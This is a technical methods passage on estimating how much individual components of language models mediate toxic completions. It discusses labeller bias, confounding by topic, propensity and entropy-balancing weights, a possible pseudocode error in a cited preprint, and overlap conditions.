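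When comparing toxicity across topics, a classifier's overall accuracy matters less than whether its error rates are the same in each topic. Jigsaw found early on that its Perspective classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. The problem persists with text written by language models. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective flagged 87 samples correctly and 508 wrongly in model-written text about gay people.

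Toxicity classifiers learn which words appear in toxic text, including words that do not make it toxic. In *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, Madhavan and Wadhawan (2024) trained simple classifiers on comments with human labels. One gave the word "gay" a toxicity score of 0.47. When they replaced the word in real sentences with alternatives that fit the context, the sentences' scores fell by only 0.17 on average. Analysts can test their own labeller similarly by changing only the subject of each completion and checking how often the label changes.

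Differences in error rates between groups can come from the choice of test items as well as from a reaction to identity words. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. Eight of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which members of the group use among themselves, and the test set included such items only for some groups. When the wording was held fixed, differences in false positives shrank towards zero, though differences in missed hate speech remained. This weakens the evidence that the model is biased against particular groups, but the analyst still has a problem, because the labeller will produce more false positives on a topic that contains more reclaimed slurs.

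These errors can create topic confounding even if topic has no effect on toxicity. Suppose 5% of completions are toxic in each of two topics, and the labeller catches 90% of the toxic ones. It wrongly flags 1% of non-toxic completions in topic A and 4% in topic B.

| Topic | Toxic and flagged | Non-toxic but flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95% | 5.45% |
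| B | 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% | 0.95 × 0.04 = 3.8% | 8.3% |

The labeller makes topic B look about 1.5 times as toxic as topic A, and nearly half of the topic B completions it flags are not toxic. With 500 prompts on each topic, a neuron that responds only to topic B would be active in 60% of the flagged completions and 49% of the rest. With correct labels, both figures would be 50%.

Comparing completions within each topic removes this false association, provided that the labelling errors are uniform within the topic. But the errors may depend on wording that varies within a topic, such as the word "you". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million news comments labelled by crowd raters. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and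 10% of the same two groups. All seven language models in the study over-flagged comments that used "you". If arguments about politics address the reader more often than film reviews do, a labeller with this bias will make politics look more toxic. Its errors will also bias comparisons within politics towards components that respond to "you".

Good overall agreement does not rule out such errors. In the crowd's labels, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply, while in Haiku's it rose by 0.93. Yue and Vance prove that even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could produce labels showing anything from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65.

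Correcting for the labeller's average error rates can make matters worse. The usual correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured rate and divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. With each topic's own error rates, it returns the true 5% for both:

(5.45 − 1) / (90 − 1) = (8.3 − 4) / (90 − 4) = 5%

Correcting with the average false-positive rate of 2.5% gives 3.4% for A and 6.6% for B, which widens the false gap from 2.85 points to about 3.3. Yue and Vance found the same problem in real data, where a similar correction more than doubled Haiku's false rise.

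Having people label a random sample of completions in each topic makes it possible to correct the detector's errors topic by topic. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) did this with posts from two groups of online communities that discuss AI. In the general communities, the detector flagged 3.1% of posts, while human raters marked 1.8%. In the polarised ones, the detector's misses and false positives nearly cancelled out. In this case the detector had understated the difference between the groups, and correcting each group separately widened it.

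The samples have to be fairly large. With 500 non-toxic completions per topic, false-positive rates of 1% and 4% differ by about three standard errors, which is enough to tell them apart. With 100 per topic, they differ by only 1.4 standard errors. Yue and Vance's method needs fewer human ratings because it sends raters the texts that matter most to the comparison. It samples these texts with known probabilities, so it can correct the labeller's predictions without assuming anything about the labeller's errors.

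### Ways to represent topic

Fotouhi and colleagues formed their three clusters with k-means. This method places a chosen number of centres among the prompts' embeddings, assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, and moves the centres to make the distances as small as possible. It takes little compute and needs no list of subjects. But the embeddings also reflect tone, length and swearing, and k-means doesn't separate these from topic, so a cluster may contain insults on every subject.

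A topic model instead uses the words themselves. The best-known type, latent Dirichlet allocation, infers topics from words that tend to occur together. It treats each topic as a set of word probabilities and each text as a mixture of topics, so a prompt can be 70% immigration and 30% crime. Each topic's most probable words are easy to inspect. However, prompts of about 12 tokens contain few words to learn from, and a slur that often appears alongside one subject can become part of that topic.

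People or a language model can instead assign each prompt to a category with a written definition. The instructions can say that "Immigrants work hard" and "Immigrants are scum" both belong under immigration, whereas k-means cannot take such an instruction. However, this labelling costs money, labellers may disagree about prompts that fit several categories, and some fragments are too short to have a clear subject. If the same language model labels both topic and toxicity, it may make related mistakes in the two labels, such as filing every hostile prompt under politics.

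The last option is to adjust for the embedding itself, without dividing it into groups. This keeps gradual differences between subjects, but also differences in hostility. If the same embedding is the treatment, adjusting for all of it leaves no variation in the prompt to compare.

### Coarse and fine topics

When topics are coarse, prompts in the same group still differ in subject, which causes residual confounding. Suppose the topic "politics" contains 200 hostile and 200 civil prompts, each about immigration or taxation, and that completions are toxic 20% of the time on immigration and 5% on taxation, whatever the tone of the prompt.

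| Prompts | On immigration | On taxation | Toxic completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hostile | 160 | 40 | 34 (17%) |
| 200 civil | 40 | 160 | 16 (8%) |

Hostile prompts still seem to raise toxicity by 9 percentage points after adjustment for "politics", although hostility has no effect here. A component that detects immigration could look responsible for this difference. Splitting "politics" into its two subjects removes the difference.

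Splitting the topics further soon leaves too few prompts in each to compare. With 1,000 prompts divided equally among 100 topics, each topic has ten prompts and, at a toxicity rate of 5%, an average of 0.5 toxic completions. If 22% of the prompts are hostile, as in RealToxicityPrompts, about 8% of the topics would have no hostile prompts even if they were spread randomly. They are concentrated in certain subjects, so the share of topics without any would be higher.

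Fine topics can also capture differences in hostility, in which case adjusting for them removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. This is called over-adjustment. Suppose 100 hostile and 100 civil prompts are all about immigration. Half of the hostile prompts contain a slur and lead to toxic completions 30% of the time, while the other half contain milder insults and do so 10% of the time. For civil prompts the rate is 5%, so hostility raises toxicity by 15 points on average, from 5% to 20%. If the clustering puts the prompts with slurs in their own topic, that topic contains no civil prompts for comparison. The analyst can compare only the milder insults with the civil prompts, and the estimate falls to 5 points. A component that responds to slurs may then seem to matter less than it does.

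Some kinds of toxicity can't be cleanly separated from topic, whichever topics the prompts cover. For example, an attack on an ethnic group has to mention or imply the group, so part of what makes the text hostile is also part of its subject.

### Testing the topic variable

The analyst can test whether a topic variable depends on hostility by rewriting a sample of hostile prompts in civil language and assigning topics again, or by using existing pairs of toxic and civil sentences, such as those in ParaDetox. If many of the prompts change topic, the variable depends on tone. Human readers can check for residual confounding by dividing a sample from each topic into narrower subjects and comparing how common each subject is among the hostile and civil prompts.

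The analyst should repeat the analysis with different numbers of topics, such as 3, 10, 30 and 100, and compare the component rankings. If the rankings keep changing as the topics get finer, the coarser topics probably left some confounding. If the rankings settle and then change abruptly, the finer topics may have absorbed hostility or run out of comparable prompts. Counting the hostile prompts that have no civil counterpart in their topic helps to tell these explanations apart. K-means can give different clusters from different starting points, so each number of topics needs several runs.

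Adjusting for topic can change the ranking of model parts through noise alone. To measure this effect, the analyst can shuffle the topic labels among the prompts, which keeps each group the same size but breaks the link between a prompt's label and its actual topic. If adjusting for the shuffled labels changes the ranking as much as adjusting for the real ones, the change is not evidence of confounding.

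Repeating the analysis with a second toxicity labeller is most informative when its training data and kinds of error differ from the first's, so Detoxify is a poor check on Perspective. If a component ranks highly with GPT-4's labels but not with human raters' labels, it may be tracking text that GPT-4 wrongly labels as toxic. Fotouhi and colleagues used one labeller and one set of three clusters, and left other ways of defining topic to future work.

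## Adjusting for topic by weighting prompts

An analyst who has a topic label for every prompt and a toxicity label for every completion can adjust for topic by weighting the prompts so that hostile and civil prompts have the same mix of topics. Fotouhi and colleagues do this, but because they estimate an indirect effect, their weights must also account for the component's activation.

### Propensity weighting

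Suppose an analyst has 500 prompts about politics and 500 about gardening. 80% of the political prompts are hostile, compared with 20% of the gardening prompts. The probability of a toxic completion is 2%, plus 10 percentage points if the prompt is hostile and another 10 if it is political. One component of the model detects politics. It is active on 90% of political prompts and 10% of gardening prompts, regardless of their tone, and has no effect on the completion.

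| Prompts | Number | Toxic completions | Component active | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political, hostile | 400 | 22% | 90% | 0.625 |
| Political, civil | 100 | 12% | 90% | 2.5 |
| Gardening, hostile | 100 | 12% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Gardening, civil | 400 | 2% | 10% | 0.625 |

Of the 500 hostile prompts, 100 lead to toxic completions (20%), compared with 20 of the 500 civil ones (4%). This 16-point gap is larger than the 10 points that hostility adds, because most of the hostile prompts are political.

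The propensity score is the probability of a treatment given the variables adjusted for. Here it is the probability that a prompt has the tone it has, given its topic. For a civil prompt it is 0.2 if the subject is politics and 0.8 if it is gardening. Inverse propensity weighting divides each prompt's contribution by this number, so that scarce combinations count for more. Analysts often also multiply by the overall frequency of the treatment, which keeps the average weight at 1 and gives the stabilised weight:

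π(*q*; *x*) = *f*(*q*) / *f*(*q* | *x*)

Here *f* is a probability, or a density if the variable is continuous. Half of all prompts are civil, so a civil political prompt has a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and a civil gardening prompt has a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The 100 civil political prompts then count as 250, and so do the 400 civil gardening prompts. The hostile prompts also count as 250 on each topic. In this reweighted set, 17% of hostile prompts and 7% of civil prompts lead to toxic completions, which gives the correct difference of 10 percentage points.

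Weighting can remove only the influence of variables the analyst recorded. It also requires every combination of tone and topic to occur in the data. If the data contained no civil political prompts, no weight could make up for their absence.

### The weight for an indirect effect

To estimate an indirect effect, the analyst needs μ(*q*, *q*′), the average toxicity when the model receives prompt *q* but the component behaves as it would on *q*′. No recorded run has this combination. However, some civil prompts produce activations that are more typical of hostile ones. Giving these runs more weight can make the distribution of activations across the civil runs match the one that hostile prompts produce.

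The exact weight follows from the identification formula for μ(*q*, *q*′):

μ(*q*, *q*′) = Σₓ Σₙ E[*y* | *q*, *n*, *x*] · *f*(*n* | *q*′, *x*) · *f*(*x*)

In the recorded runs on *q*, activations and topics occur with probability *f*(*n*, *x* | *q*). The formula instead needs *f*(*n* | *q*′, *x*) · *f*(*x*), and the weight is the ratio of the two. Bayes' rule first turns the probability of the activation given the prompt into the probability of the prompt given the activation:

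*f*(*n* | *q*′, *x*) = *f*(*n* | *x*) · *f*(*q*′ | *n*, *x*) / *f*(*q*′ | *x*)

Multiplying by *f*(*x*) turns *f*(*n* | *x*) into *f*(*n*, *x*). A second use of Bayes' rule relates this to the runs on *q*:

*f*(*n*, *x*) = *f*(*n*, *x* | *q*) · *f*(*q*) / *f*(*q* | *n*, *x*)

Substituting both results into the first formula gives

μ(*q*, *q*′) = E[*w* · *y* | *q*], where *w* = *f*(*q*) · *f*(*q*′ | *n*, *x*) / [*f*(*q* | *n*, *x*) · *f*(*q*′ | *x*)]

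The unobservable quantity has become a weighted average of toxicity over ordinary runs on *q*. Huber, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect effects of continuous treatments based on generalized propensity score*, developed this kind of weighting for continuous treatments, extending Huber's earlier work on binary ones. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Mediation Effects with A General Treatment*, rewrote the weight in terms of three stabilised weights, which is the form that Fotouhi and colleagues use:

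*w* = π(*q*; *n*, *x*) · π(*q*′; *x*) / π(*q*′; *n*, *x*)

Another use of Bayes' rule splits *w* into two factors that are easier to interpret:

*w* = [*f*(*q*) / *f*(*q* | *x*)] · [*f*(*n* | *q*′, *x*) / *f*(*n* | *q*, *x*)]

The first factor is the ordinary stabilised weight, which balances the topics. The second is the ratio of how often the recorded activation occurs under *q*′ to how often it occurs under *q*, within the same topic. If the activation is three times as common under *q*′, the run counts three times as much. When *q*′ equals *q*, the second factor is 1, so μ(*q*, *q*) needs only the ordinary weight.

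All these formulas depend on the identification assumptions. If an earlier layer confounds the component and the output, the weighted average no longer equals μ(*q*, *q*′), even though it is still easy to compute.

### A topic detector and a true mediator

The politics detector has no indirect effect, but an analyst who ignores topic would find one. It is active on 74% of hostile prompts and 26% of civil ones. Among civil prompts, completions are toxic in 8.9% of runs where the detector is active and 2.3% of runs where it is not, because the active runs are mostly political.

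| Civil runs | Political | Gardening | Expected toxic completions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector active | 90 | 40 | 10.8 + 0.8 = 11.6 | 8.9% |
| Detector inactive | 10 | 360 | 1.2 + 7.2 = 8.4 | 2.3% |

To estimate the indirect effect without topic, the analyst keeps these two rates and changes how often the detector is active from 26% to 74%:

(0.74 − 0.26) × (8.9% − 2.3%) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

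A component that has no effect on the text would therefore seem to account for a fifth of the 16-point difference between hostile and civil prompts.

When the analyst includes topic, the second factor of *w* is 1 for every run, because within a topic the detector is equally active on hostile and civil prompts. The weights for civil prompts are therefore 2.5 and 0.625, whether the analyst is estimating μ(*q*, *q*′) or μ(*q*, *q*). Civil prompts are 20% political and 80% about gardening, so both averages are

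0.2 × 2.5 × 12% + 0.8 × 0.625 × 2% = 7%

and the indirect effect is zero.

A method that returned zero for every component would also pass this test, so consider a second component that does affect toxicity. It is active on 90% of hostile prompts and 30% of civil prompts, whichever the topic. Suppose toxicity is now 2%, plus 10 percentage points if the prompt is political and 10 if this component is active. Raising the component's activation rate from 30% to 90% should then raise toxicity by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points.

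An active run on a civil prompt now has a second factor of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and an inactive run has one of 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.14. Multiplying these by the topic weights gives active and inactive runs weights of 7.5 and 0.36 for political prompts, and 1.88 and 0.09 for gardening prompts. The weighted toxicity of the civil runs is 16%, compared with 10% under the ordinary weights, so the estimate is 6 points, which is correct. Topic no longer biases the result, although it is still associated with both hostility and toxicity.

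### Why the densities are hard to estimate

In these examples, the analyst can find every probability by counting. Embeddings and activations are lists of continuous numbers, so almost every prompt has unique values and counting doesn't work.

Huber and colleagues use kernel smoothing, which estimates a density at a point from nearby observations and gives the closest ones the most influence. They studied Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. The treatment was hours of instruction, the mediator was later employment, and the outcome was the number of arrests in the fourth year. They found that about 1,000 hours or more reduced arrests directly, while the indirect effect through employment was close to zero. Hours of instruction are a single number, whereas Fotouhi and colleagues have 25 numbers for each prompt even after compression, and in that many dimensions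 few prompts have close neighbours.

This also removes one advantage of writing the weight with densities of the treatment. When the treatment is a single number and the mediator has many dimensions, *f*(*q* | *n*, *x*) is easier to model than *f*(*n* | *q*, *x*), but here the treatment and the mediator each have 25 numbers, so neither density is easy to model.

Another way to estimate the densities is to assume a shape for them. In an appendix, Fotouhi and colleagues model the embeddings on each topic as a normal distribution with its own mean and variances. To obtain *f*(*q* | *n*, *x*), they use linear regression to predict the embedding from the activation and topic, and assume normal errors. For *f*(*q*), they fit a single normal distribution to all the prompts. The weight is then an exponential function of squared distances between the embeddings and their predicted values.

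Fotouhi and colleagues did not use this version for their main analysis because they expected extreme propensity scores and unstable estimates. They model the dimensions as independent after accounting for the means, so the density is a product of one term per dimension. If a ratio of densities is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction in each of 25 dimensions, the weight is wrong by a factor of 1.5²⁵, or about 25,000. The assumptions also conflict, because if three topics have normally distributed embeddings with different means, the embeddings of all the prompts together are generally not normal. *End-to-End Balancing for Causal Continuous Treatment-Effect Estimation* (Bahadori, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Heckerman, 2022) points out that stabilised weights for continuous treatments require correct models of both the marginal and the conditional density.

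A more basic problem is that the weights are calculated by dividing by an estimated density. When the true density is small, a small error in the estimate can change the weight greatly. The software for Huber and colleagues' method drops observations with extreme scores, according to the R Documentation page for *medweightcont*.

Regression on the outcome avoids these divisions. The analyst models toxicity as a function of prompt, activation and topic, and averages the predictions over the activations expected under *q*′. Bahadori and Heckerman's *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* uses a two-stage regression for a related problem, in which confounding distorts explanations of a model's predictions. But when only 5% to 8% of completions are toxic, there are few toxic examples for fitting the toxicity model, which weighting does not require. Huber and colleagues add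 that weighting takes less computation than regression, though its estimates can vary more when the densities are close to zero.

Huang and colleagues keep the weighting but estimate each stabilised weight as a whole, without estimating its numerator and denominator separately. In a correctly weighted population, prompt and topic are independent, so for any suitable functions *u* and *v*,

E[π(*q*; *x*) · *u*(*q*) · *v*(*x*)] = E[*u*(*q*)] · E[*v*(*x*)]

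The same holds if we replace topic with the activation and topic together. The analyst cannot enforce this equation for every pair of functions on any dataset, so they enforce it for a limited set of pairs.

In simulations with 500 observations and an interaction between treatment and mediator, the average error in the total indirect effect was 0.118 with kernel-estimated densities and 0.032 with this approach. For the pure indirect effect, which Fotouhi and colleagues estimate, the error fell only from 0.036 to 0.028, and a version that assumed normal densities had an error of 0.023. The treatment, mediator and confounder in these simulations were each a single number, and Huang and colleagues warn that estimation becomes harder when the mediator or the confounders have more continuous dimensions.

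### Entropy balancing

Many sets of weights can satisfy a limited number of balancing equations, and entropy balancing chooses the most even set. *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments* (Tübbicke, 2020) describes one version for continuous treatments. Bahadori and colleagues describe another, which Fotouhi and colleagues adapt to prompt embeddings.

The analyst first subtracts the averages from all variables. For each prompt *i*, a vector *g*ᵢ then lists the numbers in the embedding, the numbers in the variables to be balanced, and every product of one of the first with one of the second. The weights solve this problem:

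minimise Σ *w*ᵢ log *w*ᵢ, subject to Σ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ = 0, Σ *w*ᵢ = 1 and *w*ᵢ ≥ 0

The objective is the negative entropy of the weights, which is smallest when all the weights are equal. The first constraint keeps each variable's weighted average equal to its average before weighting and makes the weighted average of each product zero, which removes the correlation between embedding and topic.

Solving for every weight directly would involve one unknown per prompt. The standard method, which Tübbicke sets out, gives each constraint a multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the constraint pulls the weights away from equality. Setting the derivative for each *w*ᵢ to zero shows that the solution must have the form

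*w*ᵢ = exp(−λ · *g*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(−λ · *g*ₖ)

where λ is the vector of multipliers. This is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The remaining task, called the dual problem, is to find λ:

minimise log Σᵢ exp(−λ · *g*ᵢ) + γ Σₖ |λₖ|

Without the second term, the slope of this function with respect to λ is −Σ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ. This slope is zero at the minimum, so the balancing constraints hold exactly. The function is convex, so any local minimum is also the lowest one.

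The second term is a penalty that Fotouhi and colleagues add to allow approximate balance, meaning that each weighted average in the constraints can differ from zero by up to γ. For the political and gardening prompts, let hostility and topic each be −0.5 or +0.5. Their average product is 0.15 before weighting. If γ is zero, entropy balancing reproduces the propensity weights of 2.5 and 0.625, apart from a constant factor. If γ is 0.05, some confounding remains, and the estimated total effect of hostility is 12 points, between the correct 10 and the unadjusted 16. If γ is 0.15 or more, all the weights are equal, so the weighting does not adjust for topic. Fotouhi and colleagues do not report their value of γ, which determines how much of the confounding their adjustment removes.

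The number of constraints grows quickly with the size of the vectors. An embedding has 768 dimensions, and an MLP activation has 1,536 in Bloomz 1B7 and 3,072 in Phi-3-mini, the two instruction-tuned models that Fotouhi and colleagues tested. The products of embedding and activation dimensions alone would add about 1.2 million constraints for Bloomz 1B7 and 2.4 million for Phi-3-mini. Using principal component analysis to reduce each vector to 25 numbers leaves 625 products. Three topic indicators bring the total to about 750 constraints for each component, which is still large unless there are far more prompts. Bahadori and colleagues leave the case where the numbers of constraints and prompts are similar to future work.

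Two variables can be uncorrelated and still dependent. Huang and colleagues require the set of balanced functions to grow with the sample so that the fitted formula can approach the true weight. Bahadori and colleagues present their method with first-order balancing, which uses only the variables and their products. If an embedding dimension and an activation were jointly normal, the logarithm of the true weight would contain each variable's square as well as their product. A first-order formula has no squares, so it could not reproduce that weight even with unlimited data.

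This limitation matters more for an indirect effect than for a total one. Estimating a total effect requires weights only for the recorded combinations of prompt and topic, which the constraints balance directly. Estimating an indirect effect requires π(*q*′; *n*, *x*), the weight for a prompt paired with another prompt's activation, so the analyst has to extrapolate the fitted formula to that pairing.

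### From recorded runs to an average effect

The full procedure of Fotouhi and colleagues for one component has these steps:

1. Run the model once on each prompt, and record the embedding *q*ᵢ, the component's activation *n*ᵢ, the topic cluster *x*ᵢ and the toxicity label *y*ᵢ.
2. Use entropy balancing to remove the correlation between embedding and topic, which gives λₓ and the weights π(*q*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ).
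3. Balance the embedding against activation and topic together, which gives λₙₓ.
4. For each toxic completion *i*, choose 200 comparison prompts *j* at random and calculate each pair's contribution to the indirect effect.
5. Limit the most extreme contributions and average the results.

Each contribution is the weight for μ(*q*ᵢ, *q*ⱼ) minus the weight for μ(*q*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ), multiplied by the toxicity label:

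{π(*q*ᵢ; *n*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ) · π(*q*ⱼ; *x*ᵢ) / π(*q*ⱼ; *n*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ) − π(*q*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ)} · *y*ᵢ

Only *q*ⱼ comes from the comparison prompt. The activation, topic and toxicity all come from run *i*. The formula uses only stored numbers, so the model never has to process *q*ⱼ with a different activation. With 1,000 prompts, 200 comparisons each and 25 components, patching would take 5 million additional completions, while weighting needs none beyond the original 1,000.

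Huang and colleagues need a further regression to find μ(*q*, *q*′) for a particular pair of treatments. Fotouhi and colleagues skip it because they want only an average over all prompts. The toxicity of a single completion is a poor estimate of the average toxicity under *q*ᵢ, but the errors tend to cancel over many prompts. Fotouhi and colleagues take every *q*ⱼ from the dataset to avoid asking about prompts unlike any the model received. Each *q*ⱼ is therefore realistic by itself, but its combination with *n*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ may not be.

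Softmax creates a difficulty in the fourth step. It assigns weights to the recorded combinations (*q*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ), but the contribution also needs weights for *q*ⱼ. Fotouhi and colleagues solve this by rearranging the expression into ratios. The two weights in each ratio have the same softmax denominator, which cancels:

π(*q*ᵢ; *n*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ) / π(*q*ⱼ; *n*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ) = exp(−λₙₓ · *g*(*q*ᵢ, [*n*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ])) / exp(−λₙₓ · *g*(*q*ⱼ, [*n*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ]))

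The same cancellation applies to π(*q*ⱼ; *x*ᵢ) / π(*q*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ). The only weight left outside a ratio is π(*q*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ), which belongs to a recorded combination.

Non-toxic completions add nothing to the sum because *y*ᵢ is zero, but they still help determine the balancing weights. If 75 of 1,000 completions are toxic, the algorithm calculates 75 × 200 = 15,000 contributions for each component. Using all 999 comparison prompts instead of 200 would require 74,925.

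Fotouhi and colleagues then winsorise the contributions at 5%, replacing the lowest 5% with the value at the 5th percentile and the highest 5% with the value at the 95th. This prevents a few extreme weights from dominating the average, but it can also introduce bias. Clamping 5% at each end will usually lower the average, because a contribution cannot fall below −π(*q*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ) but has no upper limit.

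The algorithm averages over toxic completions only, whereas the formula for the average indirect effect also includes non-toxic completions, which count as zero. With toxicity rates of 7.5% for Bloomz and 5.2% for Phi-3-mini, the algorithm's results are about 13 and 19 times as large as the formula's. This does not change the ranking of components within a model, but the heights of the two models' curves are not comparable. The algorithm's softmax weights also sum to 1, while stabilised weights average 1. Adjusted and unadjusted curves can be meaningfully compared only if both use the same scale.

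Because the average covers prompt changes in both directions, some of the confounding can cancel before any adjustment. Without topic weights, the politics detector has an apparent indirect effect of +3.2 points when the prompt changes from civil to hostile, and −3.2 points in the other direction. These average to zero, so even an unadjusted analysis with this estimand would not identify the detector as a source of toxicity. The cancellation is exact because the example is symmetrical. In real data, some of the bias would probably remain.

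### The position of the −1

The published algorithm appears to contain an error. Let *R* be the ratio π(*q*ᵢ; *n*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ) / π(*q*ⱼ; *n*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ), and let *T* be the topic ratio π(*q*ⱼ; *x*ᵢ) / π(*q*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ). Taking π(*q*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ) outside the brackets turns the contribution of a toxic completion into

π(*q*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ) · (*R* · *T* − 1)

Fotouhi and colleagues derive this form in their text. In their pseudocode, the −1 instead appears inside the bracket with the topic ratio:

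π(*q*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ) · *R* · (*T* − 1)

The second expression subtracts π(*q*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ) · *R* where it should subtract π(*q*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ), and the two agree only if *R* is 1.

In an analysis without topic, *T* is always 1, so the pseudocode's formula gives zero for every component. Fotouhi and colleagues report an unadjusted curve that slopes across the layers, so this formula cannot have produced it.

The formula also fails when topic is included. For the politics detector and a change from civil to hostile, *R* is 4 for political prompts and 0.25 for gardening prompts, and *T* is 0.25 and 4. The correct formula gives zero because *R* · *T* is 1 in both cases. The pseudocode's formula gives −7.5 and +0.47, and averaging over the civil prompts produces

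0.2 × 12% × (−7.5) + 0.8 × 2% × 0.47 ≈ −17 percentage points

This is impossible as a change in toxicity, since only 7% of the civil prompts lead to toxic completions after weighting for topic.

The simplest explanation is that the pseudocode has a misplaced bracket and the code uses the correct formula. Fotouhi and colleagues have not revised the preprint, which is dated 3 December 2024. Anyone who repeats the analysis should use the formula from the derivation. The original code would show which formula produced the topic-adjusted results. If Fotouhi and colleagues calculated the adjusted curve from the pseudocode and the unadjusted curve from the derivation, part of the difference between the curves would come from the change of formula, so the difference would not measure confounding by topic.

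## Checking that the compared prompts are comparable

Weighting can give rare prompts more influence, but it can't add information about them. If there are only three civil prompts about politics, the estimate depends on how the model happened to complete those three. Positivity (also called overlap) requires certain combinations of variables to be possible. This is especially hard to meet for an indirect effect, because the combinations include the component's activation as well as the prompt and its topic.

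### Positivity when the prompt determines the activation

Fotouhi and colleagues take their version of the condition from Huber and colleagues:

*f*(*q* | *n*, *x*) > 0 for every valid *q*, *n* and *x*

For any activation *n* on topic *x*, every valid prompt *q* must have some chance of having produced it. We can estimate μ(*q*, *q*′) from recorded runs only if some prompts like *q* produced activations typical of *q*′. Suppose a neuron's activation exceeds 5 only when the prompt contains a slur. Then no run with a civil prompt has an activation above 5, so the recordings contain no evidence of what the model would write if a civil prompt were paired with such an activation.

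This condition is hard to meet in a transformer because the prompt determines each component's activation. A detailed enough record of the activation also identifies the prompt. Even recording only whether each of 25 neurons is on or off allows 2²⁵, or about 34 million, patterns. If the neurons were independent and each was on half the time, 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have 1,000 different patterns. The full MLP activations that Fotouhi and colleagues recorded are far more detailed.

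If each activation belongs to only one prompt, *f*(*q*′ | *n*, *x*) is zero for every other prompt. The weight for μ(*q*, *q*′) has this density in its numerator, so that weight is zero too. Each toxic completion's contribution to the indirect effect then becomes −π(*q*ᵢ; *x*ᵢ), which doesn't depend on the component. An analyst who knew the densities exactly would therefore get the same negative effect for every component.

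Entropy balancing does not reveal when a combination of prompt and activation could not occur. Its weights are exponentials, which are never zero, so it gives even an impossible combination a finite weight.

Activations recorded during generation vary between runs on the same prompt because the model has already written different text. That text is part of the outcome, so this variation doesn't provide the overlap that the analysis needs.

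Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that the deterministic link may violate positivity. Their compression to 25 numbers makes it more likely that other prompts produce similar activations, but 25 numbers can still distinguish every prompt, as the on/off example shows. They don't report the sizes of their weights or an effective sample size, so it is unclear how much overlap the compression restored.

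### What weak overlap costs

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones:

ESS = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

If politics and gardening are equally common in a collection, and 80% of political prompts and 20% of gardening prompts are hostile, then 200 of every 1,000 civil prompts are about politics and 800 are about gardening. The table compares this collection with one in which the hostile shares are 99% and 1%. As in the earlier example, completions are toxic after 12% of civil political prompts and 2% of civil gardening prompts.

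| | 80% and 20% hostile | 99% and 1% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Civil prompts about politics | 200, weight 2.5 | 10, weight 50 |
| Civil prompts about gardening | 800, weight 0.625 | 990, weight 0.505 |
| Effective sample size | 640 | 40 |
| Expected toxic completions on politics | 24 | 1.2 |
| Standard error of the weighted toxicity rate | 1.2 points | 5.1 points |

With hostile shares of 99% and 1%, ten prompts carry half the total weight. At Bloomz's toxicity rate of 7.5%, ten prompts would produce an average of 0.75 toxic completions, with a 46% chance of none. At Phi-3-mini's rate of 5.2%, they would produce an average of 0.52, with a 59% chance of none.

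Each of the ten prompts has 5% of the weight, so changing one toxicity label moves the estimate by 5 percentage points. The correct weighted toxicity rate for civil prompts is 7%. The analyst would estimate it at about 1% if none of the ten completions were toxic, 6% if one were, and 11% if two were.

Estimating an indirect effect takes still more data, because the weight also depends on how much more common each activation is on hostile prompts than on civil ones. For the component that is active on 90% of hostile prompts and 30% of civil prompts, the effective sample size falls from 640 to 236. If the component were active on 99% of hostile prompts and 1% of civil ones, it would fall to 6.5. Recorded runs therefore provide the least information about components that respond selectively to hostility, which are the ones analysts most want to study.

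### Overlap in many dimensions

Adjusting for more variables makes the analyst less likely to miss a confounder, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, which weakens overlap. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) work out how severe this problem is for strict overlap, the condition that every propensity score lies between some positive number η and 1 − η. Many modern estimators need this condition for their accuracy guarantees.

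Strict overlap limits how much two groups can differ. Suppose half the prompts are hostile, and the analyst adjusts for *p* variables that are uncorrelated within each group and have a standard deviation of 1. The average difference between the groups' means can then be at most

√(1/[η(1 − η)] − 4) / √*p*

For η = 0.1, the limit is 0.53 standard deviations with 25 variables and 0.10 with 768. Hostile and civil prompts that differed by 0.2 standard deviations in every dimension of a 768-dimensional embedding would violate strict overlap, although no single dimension would look badly unbalanced. The limit may not tighten as dimensions are added if a few underlying factors account for most of the variation. Some dimensions of real embeddings are correlated, so 0.10 is only a rough guide.

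D'Amour and colleagues also point out that if a variable is normally distributed in each group, strict overlap fails whenever the two distributions differ. The ratio of their densities then grows without limit in the tails. The parametric weights in Fotouhi and colleagues' appendix are ratios of normal densities with different means, so they can become arbitrarily large.

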